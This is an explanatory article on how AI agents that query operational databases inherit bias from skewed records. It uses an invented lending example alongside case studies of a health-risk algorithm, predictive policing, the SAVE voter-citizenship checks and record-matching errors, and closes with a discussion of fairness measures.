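# How AI agents inherit bias from the databases they query

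## What does it mean for an AI agent to inherit bias from a database?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps, such as querying a database, to complete a task. It is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Many of the databases that agents query are operational databases, which hold the accounts, claims, case files and other records that an organisation keeps to run its daily business, rather than data collected for research or for training a model. An agent inherits bias when its decisions differ systematically between groups of people because of the records it reads, and not because of anything its model learned in training. For example, a bank's agent might apply the same rule to every applicant but reject one group more often because the bank's records understate how often that group repaid its loans.

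Definitions of an agent vary. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents loosely, as systems that sense and change their surroundings with some autonomy and use tools to reach a goal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely deployed systems, does not settle on a definition, but it includes a system only if it works with little oversight, breaks a broad goal into parts, uses tools to change things and can handle loosely worded instructions. Thirteen of the 30 systems are platforms for automating business tasks, the type most likely to work with operational records. For the study of inherited bias, an agent's most important property is that it decides what to look up.

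Lenders already use agents for part of their work. TD (2026), a Canadian bank group, announced agents that classify the documents in a mortgage application, calculate the client's income, check the figures against policy and write a summary for the underwriter, the employee who assesses the loan. TD says this takes under three minutes on average, down from 15 hours. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the system also gathers missing documents, and PYMNTS's *Mortgage Underwriters Get an AI Agent Assist* reports that a human underwriter receives the output before any decision. The example that follows uses an invented agent that, unlike TD's, makes decisions without a person.

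### One decision, step by step

A relational database, the usual kind in business, stores records in tables. Each row stands for one borrower, claim or order, and each column holds one fact about it. The list of tables and columns is called the schema. To retrieve data, a person or program sends a query, an instruction that specifies which rows to fetch and what to compute from them. Queries are normally written in SQL, the standard language for relational databases.

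Suppose a lender has a table of 10,000 past borrowers, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. The groups might differ in race, national origin or another protected attribute, meaning a characteristic by which the law or the analyst forbids treating people differently without justification. In each group, 80% of borrowers repaid. But only B's borrowers use a certain payment channel, and it loses 15% of B's repayments before they reach the table. As a result, the table shows 120 of the 800 B borrowers who repaid as not having repaid.

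| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 7,200 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Borrowers whom the table shows as having repaid | 7,200 (80%) | 680 (68%) |
| Agent's decision on a new applicant | Approve | Refuse |

The second row of figures shows what is true of these people (the ground truth). The agent has access only to the third row.

Its work begins with a request in ordinary language. A loan officer asks whether to lend to a new applicant from group B, under a standing rule to approve when at least 75% of similar past borrowers repaid. The agent needs a number from the table, and it can get one through text-to-SQL, the translation of an ordinary request into SQL. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, give a one-line case: "How many orders were placed in 2023?" becomes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`.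 The system has to match "how many" to a count and "in 2023" to a condition on the year column. They define the task as finding the most probable query Q given the question q and the schema S:

Q̂ = arg max Pr(Q | q, S), taken over all possible queries Q.

Neither q nor S describes how the rows got into the table, so a system can perfectly solve the task as defined and still have no information about the faulty payment channel.

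For the applicant from B, the query might be `SELECT AVG(repaid) FROM loans WHERE customer_group = 'B'`, where the column `repaid` holds a 1 or a 0. The database returns 0.68. The model reads that figure together with the original request and finds it below 0.75, so the agent refuses the loan. For an applicant from A, the same query with `'A'` in place of `'B'` returns 0.80, and the agent approves the loan.

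An agent can also read past cases directly. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents or records and adds them to the language model's input before the model answers. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) lists tables, documents and code repositories as typical material. The lender's agent might fetch the ten past files most like the applicant's and judge from those. The missing repayments would be absent from these files too, so on average 6.8 files in ten from group B would show a repaid loan, against 8 in ten from group A.

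Whether the agent refuses anyone depends on which borrowers it treats as similar. The table records 7,880 of 10,000 borrowers, or 78.8%, as having repaid, so an agent that grouped them all together would approve everyone. Refusals start once the agent's way of picking similar borrowers separates B from A. Using the group column will do that, and so will using any column that tracks it, such as payment channel. The overall repayment rate is only 1.2 points below the true rate, so a check on the table's total could easily miss a 12-point error in the smaller group.

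### Records, query and training

In the lender's case, the fault is entirely in the records. Unequal decisions can also come from the query or the model's training, and each source needs a different fix. IBM's *Discriminatory actions risk for AI*, an entry in its catalogue of AI risks, makes nearly the same distinction. It attributes discrimination by agents to their own actions, the resources they consult and how they select those resources.

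Inherited bias, in the strict sense, comes from skewed records, which can leave people out, mismeasure them or be out of date. In the position paper *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, Zhang (2026) describes the underlying problem: "database answers are true of the database, not the world". Zhang proposes that a data system certify an agent's claims by checking them against what the query returned. This check could certify that "the table shows 68% of group B as having repaid", but not that "68% of group B repaid", because the second claim is about the world and no check inside the database can settle it. An agent that acts on the number treats the first claim as if it were the second.

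A query can produce skewed results from records with no false entries. Suppose the payment channel lost nothing but posted each payment two days late. A query that counted only payments posted by the due date would find fewer good borrowers in B than in A. The model would have taken "repaid" to mean "posted on time", and column names rarely prevent this mistake. Dave and colleagues note that names in real schemas often fail to reflect business meaning, and that models compute terms such as "revenue" or "active users" inconsistently when nobody has defined them. A query can also change who is considered. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (Abiteboul and Stoyanovich, 2018) discusses automated decisions and predates language-model agents. It describes a hypothetical query that passes 900 men and 100 women to a selection program, where a slightly looser query would have passed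 1,000 men and 500 women. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich argue that loosening the query may work better than forcing the program to favour women afterwards.

When most people speak of a biased AI, they mean one that learned its bias in training. Dave and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how such bias could affect a database query: a model that saw many training questions about "high-income regions" might add that filter to a neutral request. *Uncovering and Categorizing Social Biases in Text-to-SQL* (2023) introduced a test set, *BiaSpider*, to measure social bias in three text-to-SQL models, and all three wrote queries with severe biases. These were fine-tuned models of an earlier generation, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

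A more recent laboratory test, *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of training. It gave four models invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, and changed only the name to suggest a different race or gender. Over 7,909 decisions, it found a few small effects, all in hiring, that were 0.16 to 0.31 of the ordinary variation between repeated runs. Names suggesting white men scored lowest. Each model received a complete profile, without running any tools or retrieving records from a database. The invented lender's agent could therefore pass this test and still refuse everyone in group B.

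This is how a model with no prejudice produces unequal decisions. It applies the same 75% rule to both groups, but the numbers it compares differ because of a payment channel that isn't described in its input.

### Error and unfairness

Statisticians use "bias" for an error that pushes in one direction however much data one gathers, whereas random error shrinks as records accumulate. If the channel had lost nothing, and the lender treated its past borrowers as a random sample of the people it might serve, the 80% figure for group B would still have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.4 points for group A, which has nine times as many borrowers. Even accurate records therefore give less certain figures for smaller groups. The 12-point shortfall in B is bias, because the table would still show 68% if B had 100,000 borrowers instead of 1,000.

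Both errors can affect the same decision. Suppose the agent draws ten files at random from the applicant's own group and approves the loan if at least eight show a repaid loan. With accurate records, it would approve about two in three applicants from either group, and the refusals would be due to chance in which files it drew. With the lost repayments, it would still approve about two in three applicants from A, but only one in three from B.

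Unfairness is a judgement about how a decision treats people, so an error in the data does not by itself establish it. If the channel had served everybody and lost 15% of all repayments, the table would show a 68% repayment rate for both groups, and the agent would refuse every applicant. That would be a serious error, but it would create no inequality between A and B. Conversely, suppose that only 68% of group B really had repaid. The table would be accurate, and the agent would still refuse all of B, including the majority who would have repaid. Whether that is unfair depends on the standard used. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich call fairness "subjective, context-dependent and highly politicized" and expect no general agreement on it. They point to the long dispute in American law between disparate treatment (handling people differently because of their group) and disparate impact (a neutral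 rule that falls harder on one group). The borrower table was designed to be an easy case, because both groups repaid at the same rate and nothing in the borrowers' conduct could justify treating them differently.

### From a program or a clerk to an agent

Inherited bias existed before AI agents. A fixed program with the same 75% rule would refuse group B just as reliably, and so would a clerk who trusted the table. The reasons for studying agents separately come mostly from position papers, engineering surveys and small laboratory tests, none of which measured inherited bias in a deployed system.

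An agent writes its queries as it works, whereas a fixed program runs queries that someone wrote in advance and an auditor can read. The agent often has to work this way. In an example from *FlexSQL* (2026), which presents a text-to-SQL agent, the correct filter is a set of codes from "MS-01" to "MS-09" that nobody could find without looking at the stored values. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded OpenAI's o3 model attempting 22 tasks twice each, all of which needed data from two databases. The model sent an average of 12.7 SQL queries per attempt, of which about seven explored tables and columns and only one or two attempted the whole question. An auditor of the lender's agent might therefore have to read a dozen queries per application, with no assurance that the agent had run the same ones for applicants from A and B.

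Agents also work at high volume. Liu and colleagues estimate that a single agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. When a clerk turns down a few people from group B each week, there is time for someone to complain and for a colleague to investigate. An agent can apply the same wrong figure to a year's applications in an afternoon, as fixed programs have long been able to do. Each refusal looks sensible on its own, since 68 is less than 75. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) raises a similar worry about the models' own biases: "individually reasonable decisions could collectively produce disparate outcomes". Zhang also points out that agents save and reuse answers, so a stored note that group B repays at 68% could remain in use even after the table is corrected.

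The agent may not know how the table was made, whereas a clerk at the branch might remember that the channel dropped payments all spring. Liu and colleagues expect agents to lack awareness of the underlying data and to make up for it by exploring. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) likewise describes agents that send many tiny queries to learn what data exists and whether it is useful. But an agent exploring the `repaid` column would find nothing odd, because every row holds a valid one or zero. Knowledge of the fault has to come from outside the table. Dave and colleagues report that in LinkedIn's text-to-SQL system, adding descriptions, past queries and usage notes to the bare schema raised the share of correct or nearly correct answers from about 9% to about 48%. Such notes could also warn the agent about the payment channel, provided that somebody at the lender had noticed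 the fault and written it down.

An agent might also do better than the clerk. It could compare repayment rates across payment channels in seconds, notice that one differs from the rest, and ask a person why. Few clerks would have time for this. Whether agents do it without prompting is an open question, and there is little evidence from live operational data. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 45 data science agents in 2025 and found that the agents rarely connected to live databases and that more than 90% lacked explicit trust or safety mechanisms.

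## How do database records come to misrepresent people?

The lender's table was wrong because one payment channel lost some repayments. Real databases misrepresent people in at least five ways. They can omit people or facts about them, record a stand-in for the quantity that matters, capture only the events that somebody looked for, go out of date, or attach one person's details to someone else. The best-documented cases are a program that scored patients' health risk, software that forecast crime, and a government check on voters' citizenship. None of these is an AI agent, but an agent that read the same records would start from the same errors.

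### Missing people and missing values

An operational database gains a record when somebody deals with the organisation, for instance by opening an account or seeing a doctor, so it holds little about people who seldom do this and nothing about people who never do. Even a census, which tries to count everybody, misses some groups more than others. From a follow-up survey, the U.S. Census Bureau estimated that the 2020 census had undercounted Black residents by a net 3.3% or so and Hispanic residents by about 5.0%, while overcounting non-Hispanic white residents by about 1.6%. A bank or clinic makes no comparable effort to reach everyone, so its gaps may well be larger.

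A record can also lack a fact about a person, often because the organisation did not need it when it created the record. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs the public pension system, has records on everyone who has ever applied for a Social Security number, more than 500 million people. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, reports in *Trump Administration's Legally Dubious Misuse of Social Security Data* that about a quarter of these records do not indicate citizenship. The SSA asked for no evidence of citizenship before 1972 and did not collect the information consistently until 1981, so many of the records without it belong to people who are now at least 45. The gaps did little harm while the SSA used the records to pay benefits, but they became a problem once other agencies started using the records to check citizenship.

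The effect of a blank field on a decision depends on how the user handles it. Users often delete every row that has a blank, which is harmless if blanks fall at random, but they seldom do. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2020) examined the Adult dataset, a set of American survey responses from the 1990s that researchers use to test income prediction programs. Country of origin was blank about four times as often for non-white people as for white people. Deleting the incomplete rows from the dataset's training portion removes 2,399 of 32,561 people. About 14% of those removed earned more than $50,000, compared with 25% of those who remain, so the deletion also makes the population look richer than it was. An agent that filters out incomplete rows in an operational database would run the same risk.

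Deleting incomplete rows can distort a group's repayment rate even when every remaining entry is accurate. Suppose the lender's payment channel lost nothing, so that both groups correctly show an 80% repayment rate, but the employer column is blank for 5% of group A and 20% of group B. Deleting the incomplete rows leaves 8,550 borrowers in A and 800 in B. If the 200 people deleted from B mostly had informal jobs and 190 of them repaid, the repayment rate for the rest of B falls to 610 out of 800, or 76%. If fewer than 80% of the 200 had repaid, the deletion would have raised group B's rate instead. The direction of the error depends on why the values are missing, which the table seldom records.

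### Proxy labels

Organisations record what they need for their own business, so a health insurer's database has a precise figure for what each patient cost but none for how much care each patient needed. Someone who wants to find the neediest patients is likely to use cost as a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one they want to measure.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this kind scored about 200 million people a year. This program used a patient's past insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical cost for the coming year. At the hospital in the study, a score above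 the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the extra help, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

Unlike most outsiders, these researchers had both the program's scores and the health records of the people it scored, 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients seen between 2013 and 2015. They could therefore compare how ill patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, about 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results than white patients with the same score.

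The program predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But at the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year. The researchers attribute the difference to obstacles such as distance and time off work, to how doctors treat Black patients, and to how much those patients trust doctors. People who get less care than they need cost less, and the program treated lower cost as a sign of better health.

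The study estimates the effect of a correction in two ways. In one simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those marked for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, an estimate of how far the program was from treating equally sick people equally. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained new models on the same data, changing only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This second experiment is the better guide to what changing the predicted quantity can achieve.

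Recorded chronic conditions are also only a proxy for illness. Patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on file, so the true gap in illness may have been wider than the one the researchers measured. The program's spending forecast would suit an insurer setting next year's budget, but it was a mistake to use it to rank patients by need.

The program's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. In a test on past data, a revised score that combined predictions of health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. News reports named the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and in October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about the findings. In a 2021 guide, the *Algorithmic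 Bias Playbook*, members of the research team advised organisations to start by comparing what a program should predict with what it does predict. A 2024 federal rule required health providers to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination from such tools.

### Selective recording

Drug possession has no victim to report it, so nearly all records of it come from officers' own stops and searches. These records depend on where officers spend their time. A map drawn from them shows where police found drugs, which may differ from where people use them.

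Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared estimated drug use with recorded drug arrests in Oakland, California. They used a simulated population matching the city's residents and a national drug-use survey to estimate how many users lived in each area. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but recorded drug arrests were concentrated in a few mostly poor and non-white neighbourhoods, which had about 200 times as many as the rest of Oakland. The researchers then ran the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting product, on the police records to select where police should patrol on each day of 2011. Patrolling those places would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

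They also simulated what would happen if the program's choices affected its future data. They assumed that sending officers to a place would raise the number of crimes recorded there by 20%, added these crimes to the database and ran the forecast again. The program gave steadily higher odds of crime in the places it had already chosen.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained why with a small mathematical model. A police force has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B, with n_A and n_B recorded crimes. Each day it sends the officer to one of them at random, with probabilities that match the records:

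p = n_A / (n_A + n_B) for A, and 1 − p for B.

An officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B. Each discovery adds one record to that neighbourhood's total. On average, A therefore gains p × λ_A records a day and B gains (1 − p) × λ_B.

Suppose the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, but the database starts with 60 records for A and 40 for B. On average, 60% of new records will come from A because the officer goes there 60% of the time, so the new data seem to confirm the old. A's share of the records eventually settles, usually between 50% and 70%, but nothing in the process corrects it towards the true 50%, so the force becomes more certain as data accumulate without becoming more accurate.

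Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the model, neighbourhood A ends up with all the patrols if it has even slightly more crime than B. When the difference is small, this can take a very long time. Each neighbourhood's records grow in proportion to their current number and to its crime rate, λ, so when B's records multiply by k, A's multiply by about k raised to the power λ_A/λ_B. Suppose A has 10% more crime than B and both start with 50 records. By the time B has 500 records, A has about 630 and receives 56% of patrols for 52% of the crime. By the time B's records have grown a thousandfold, A receives 67% of patrols.

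The results of both studies depend on their assumptions. In the model by Ensign and colleagues, the police follow the records exactly, old records never expire, and crime rates stay the same however many officers patrol. The runaway result also requires that police discover every crime in the database. When the researchers added crimes reported by residents, which come in regardless of where officers are, the feedback weakened but did not disappear. Lum and Isaac assumed that survey respondents of different races were about equally honest about drug use, and they chose the 20% increase instead of measuring it. They also tested an algorithm, not actual policing in Oakland, and PredPol said its product did not forecast drug crime.

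A randomised trial in Los Angeles gives some contrary evidence. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when police followed a forecasting program with arrests on days when they followed human analysts' maps, and found no significant difference in their racial make-up. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol. The trial suggests that the program did not add to any skew already in the analysts' choices, but because the analysts also worked from police records, it cannot show whether those records were skewed. The feedback mechanism is sound given its assumptions, but the size of its effect in real police work remains uncertain.

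Lending can create a similar loop. Once the invented lender's agent refuses everyone in group B, the table stays at 680 repaid loans out of 1,000, because the borrowers who could have shown that the figure was wrong don't get loans.

### Stale records

A record can be correct when someone makes it and wrong years later because the person's circumstances have changed. If one group's circumstances change more often than another's, or its members have less reason to report changes, its records will be wrong more often. For example, people who were citizens at birth mostly stay citizens, so their old records are usually still right. But immigrants who have become citizens (naturalised citizens) have older records that describe them as foreign nationals, which was correct at the time but no longer is.

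In 2025 and 2026, American states checked tens of millions of voters against such records. They used Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs through its immigration branch, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). SAVE is an automated lookup that compares entries in a set order, not an AI agent. Its original purpose was to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In the government's court filing in defence of SAVE, *Emergency Motion for an Immediate Administrative Stay and Stay Pending Appeal*, Shumate, Freeman and colleagues (2026) explain that the older version accepted one request at a time and needed an immigration number, which most people born in the country do not have.

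A March 2025 executive order directed the Department of Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration (SSA) to help states check voters. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched the new system a week later, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The system covered citizens born in the United States, searched SSA records and let states upload voter records in bulk.

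The SSA's file was an especially weak source on naturalised citizens. Immigrants with permission to work often receive a Social Security number years before they become citizens. According to CBPP, until 2024 the SSA learned of a naturalisation only when the person visited an office with the papers, and nobody had to do so before replacing a card or claiming benefits. In 2024 the SSA began to update its file automatically from DHS data. The government suspended these updates in March 2025, two months before SAVE began to search the same file.

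#### From a lookup to a list of suspects

A state uploads a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. SAVE searches the SSA file first and receives a citizenship indicator. If the indicator suggests the voter is not a citizen, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 other federal systems. According to Shumate and colleagues, an analyst then reviews any unresolved case.

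Earlier documents suggest that many cases did not get that far. Campaign Legal Center, which is suing over the checks, cites USCIS records from December 2025 in *What Is the SAVE System?*. The records show that SAVE could not search DHS files without the immigration number, which the SSA often lacked, so many results rested on SSA data alone. *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, quotes an October 2025 assessment in which DHS said that searches by Social Security number did not allow a second or third step of review. A search could therefore miss the best evidence of a person's naturalisation even when DHS had it on file.

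SAVE processed 59.7 million voter queries between January 2025 and April 2026. By then, 27 states had registered to use it to check voters. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained results up to late August 2025. Of the voters checked by that point, SAVE had identified 96.3% as citizens and 0.04% as noncitizens. It could not find or needed more information about another 3.1%, and the rest had died.

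Texas uploaded its full roll of more than 18 million voters to SAVE and in October 2025 announced 2,724 "potential noncitizens". It passed the names to counties to investigate but gave them little guidance. Some counties searched for proof of citizenship, while others only wrote to the voters to ask for it. Michigan Public describes Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a citizen as a teenager when his parents naturalised. He had a US passport and had voted for almost ten years. Denton County cancelled his registration because he had not shown proof of citizenship within 30 days of a single letter. USCIS warned in a fact sheet that SAVE might fail to confirm people who became citizens through their parents.

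The estimate of how many Texans SAVE had wrongly flagged grew as officials investigated further. In early 2026, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from 97 counties and found that just over 5% of the people SAVE had flagged were citizens. In July, Contreras (2026) reported in *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* that the state had told counties to reinstate any voters they had removed who had already given proof of citizenship to the Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licences. By September, counties had confirmed at least 578 of the 2,724 flagged voters (21%) as citizens, according to Knutson (2026) in *Supreme Court revives DHS use of flawed immigration database for voter purges*. Contreras (2026) reports in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* that the state also referred 117 people for investigation.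 About 2,000 people fall into neither group. Some are certainly noncitizens. In Denton County, 14 flagged voters had stated on their forms that they were not citizens, and staff had registered them by mistake. Others may be citizens who never opened the letter, so 21% is a minimum.

Missouri began with about 6,000 voters it already had reason to doubt. In November 2025 it sent counties lists of the people SAVE had flagged and told officials to temporarily bar them from voting while the state checked the results. The Texas Tribune reports that the second person on Boone County's list was a man the clerk's staff had helped register at his naturalisation ceremony. More than 70 clerks from both parties complained to the speaker of the Missouri House. When the state asked why one voter's result had changed, USCIS replied that SAVE had since gained access to passport data. In January the state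 sent out much shorter lists.

| Place | People on the list after the SAVE check | What later checks showed |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 | At least 578 were citizens (21%) |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 65 had already proved citizenship to the state, the county said (67%) |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 dropped off the revised list (81%) |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 dropped off the revised list (55%) |
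| Utah | 8,836 | Officials could not immediately verify 486, and confirmed one noncitizen |

The Travis County figure comes from The Washington Times (2026), and Utah's from FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026). The rows are not directly comparable. Missouri used SAVE before the passport data was added, and it checked only voters it had already picked out as doubtful, who probably included a higher share of naturalised citizens. Utah also started with a selected group, the 71,314 voters whose citizenship its driver's licence records did not settle. SAVE was useful there because it cleared about 62,000 of them, even though almost nobody left on the list proved to be a noncitizen.

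The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the most recent estimate, which covers more than one state, on 7 December 2026. *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) describes its study as the first systematic one. SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked as possible noncitizens, and 22% of those flagged were citizens. The think tank considers the true share "likely higher". *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the 22% figure is based on four jurisdictions with detailed data, and that the think tank still considered SAVE valuable as an initial screen.

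#### High accuracy and many wrong flags

At the study's rates, SAVE would flag 180 of every million voters it checks, about 40 of them wrongly. It therefore avoids wrongly flagging 99.996% of voters, even though 22% of its flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags is this high because noncitizens are so rare on voter rolls that even a tiny error rate among citizens produces wrong flags in numbers comparable to the right ones.

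An overall rate also doesn't show who the 40 people are. Suppose that naturalised citizens make up a tenth of the million voters and receive all the wrong flags. Their risk is one in 2,500, and everyone else's is zero. An official who looks only at the 99.996% figure would have no reason to suspect this difference.

The Washington Times reports that USCIS told Congress its accuracy had fallen from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. That rate covers only the cases that staff checked by hand, so it doesn't measure how many of SAVE's flags are correct. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports the system, told the newspaper that 98% was good for a government program. The same article reports that SAVE had flagged more than 25,000 people by March 2026. If the Bipartisan Policy Center's 22% held across the country, about 5,500 of them would be citizens, though four jurisdictions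 are a weak basis for a national estimate.

#### The government's defence and the courts

The government's main argument is that SAVE confirms citizenship where it can and returns the other cases to the state, without declaring anyone a noncitizen. Shumate and colleagues point out that the states' agreements require them to seek more evidence, contact the voter and offer a hearing or similar process before removing anyone. On this view, Texas, rather than SAVE, cancelled the registrations. They also argue that the new version helps voters because it confirms the citizenship of more people than the old one and leaves fewer for states to question. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, told The Texas Tribune and ProPublica that he did not consider its launch reckless or untested.

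The Utah figures support the claim that SAVE can clear many people. The argument about responsibility is weaker in practice because it relies on states to treat a flag as an open question. Missouri suspended voters before checking, and Texas law requires officials to cancel a registration after 30 days without a reply. An agent that reads "not confirmed" in a results column could also treat it as grounds for suspending or removing a voter, and could act faster.

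On 22 June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the new version of SAVE. It held that the overhaul broke the Social Security Act's confidentiality rules, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, and that the agencies had used citizenship data "that they knew to be unreliable". A federal court in Florida then ordered the government to restore the new features for four states that had sued separately. In early September the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the June ruling, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump administration effort to reinstate SAVE voter purge database* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group and one of the plaintiffs.

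The Supreme Court paused the ruling on 25 September. The vote was six to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). States may use the new SAVE while the appeal continues, but the Court has not decided whether the overhaul was lawful. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in her dissent, which Knutson quotes, that burdening even a few lawful voters outweighed any harm to the government from waiting.

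### Records linked to the wrong person

Much of what an organisation knows about a person comes from joining records in different databases. Entity matching is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same person. It is easy when both records contain the same reliable identifying number. Without one, a program compares names, birth dates and addresses, and it can join the records of two different people or fail to join two records of the same person. A stricter matching rule produces fewer false matches but more missed ones.

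SAVE, the federal system for checking citizenship, can match a voter to someone else's record or miss the voter's own. Many states hold only the last four digits of a voter's Social Security number, which makes it easier to confuse people who share a name. Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official, told ProPublica that a citizen named Jane Smith could lose her vote because of another Jane Smith who is not a citizen. SAVE can also miss a voter's record when a name has changed or is misspelled. Campaign Legal Center reports that several states' chief election officials warned DHS about married women in particular. No published count shows how many of SAVE's wrong flags come from matching errors and how many from outdated records.

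False matches are more likely for people with common names. Suppose 40,000 people share a first name and surname, with birth dates spread evenly over 70 years. They form about 800 million pairs. Roughly 31,000 of those pairs share a birth date, and about three also share the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. If only 400 people share the name, the expected number of pairs that match on all three is about 0.0003. A name shared by a hundred times as many people produces about ten thousand times as many coincidences. More people face this risk in communities where a few surnames are very common.

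In a laboratory study, *Through the Fairness Lens*, Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in matching software. They tested a range of matching methods, using data that included two datasets about people that they built for the study. Unfair results tended to appear when one group was much larger than the others, and when names within one group resembled each other more than names in another. Both conditions are common in ordinary customer databases.

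In 2018 Georgia compared each voter registration form with driver's licence or SSA records and put the application on hold if the details did not match exactly, so a missing hyphen could be enough to hold it up. That October, the Associated Press found more than 53,000 applications on hold. Nearly 70% were from Black applicants, in a state whose population was about 32% Black. The state's chief election official said that people on the list could still vote if they showed identification, and he blamed a voter registration group for submitting careless forms. Even if he was right about the forms, the rule turned small clerical errors into a burden that fell mainly on Black applicants.

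The Georgia figures show who was on hold, but not how many of the mismatches were mistakes. *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors* (Huber, Meredith and colleagues, 2021) examined mistakes in Wisconsin, which had used records from other agencies to list voters who seemed to have moved house. The study counted people on the list who then voted in 2018 at their supposedly old address. At least 4% had done so, and voters from racial minorities were about twice as likely as white voters to be among them. The true error rate must be higher, since the count leaves out people who had not moved and did not vote.

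Matching errors are especially hard to notice later. A blank is visible and a date can show that an entry is old, but when a program joins two people's records, the result looks like any other complete row. Unless the database keeps the original records and a note of how closely they matched, neither a clerk nor an agent can tell that part of the row belongs to someone else.

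## Which fairness measures detect the bias, and what do they miss?

Some fairness measures count who is in a dataset, and others compare the decisions that different groups receive. Researchers developed most of them for trained prediction models and risk scores, and have tested them much more on those systems than on agents. But the formulas need only a list of people, decisions and outcomes, so an auditor can apply them to an agent too. The invented lender is a good test case because we know what actually happened. In both groups, 80% of borrowers repaid, but a faulty payment channel lost 15% of group B's repayments.

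### Counting the records

The survey *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to check whether a dataset holds enough records of each group. The representation rate compares the sizes of the groups, and coverage counts each group on its own:

representation rate = n_smallest / n_largest

group g has coverage if n_g > k

Here n is a number of records and k is a threshold that the analyst chooses. In the lender's table the representation rate is 1,000/9,000, or 0.11, far below the survey's example value of 0.8. B still passes the coverage test, because its 1,000 records are well above both a threshold of 100 and the survey's rule of thumb of 20 to 50. A low representation rate need not indicate a fault, since a group that makes up a tenth of the customers should make up about a tenth of an accurate table.

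Neither measure detects the lost repayments. The channel lost payments but no borrowers, so group B has 1,000 rows with or without the fault. Counting by outcome as well as group also misses the problem. The fault raises the number of B borrowers recorded as failing to repay from 200 to 320, so coverage of that subgroup appears to improve.

For trained models, wrong labels can do more harm than missing people. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on deliberately damaged data and tested them on undamaged data. One task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 in the Adult dataset. With undamaged training data, the model recognised high-earning men 8 percentage points more often than high-earning women. Removing 80% of the women from the training data widened the gap only to 9 points, and removing all of them widened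 it to 21. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners had the same effect as removing every woman. The pattern generally held across seven datasets, especially where other columns revealed a person's group. The lender's fault is of this kind, because it labels repayers as non-repayers. Group size still matters for an agent that computes a rate directly from the rows, because it needs enough of them.

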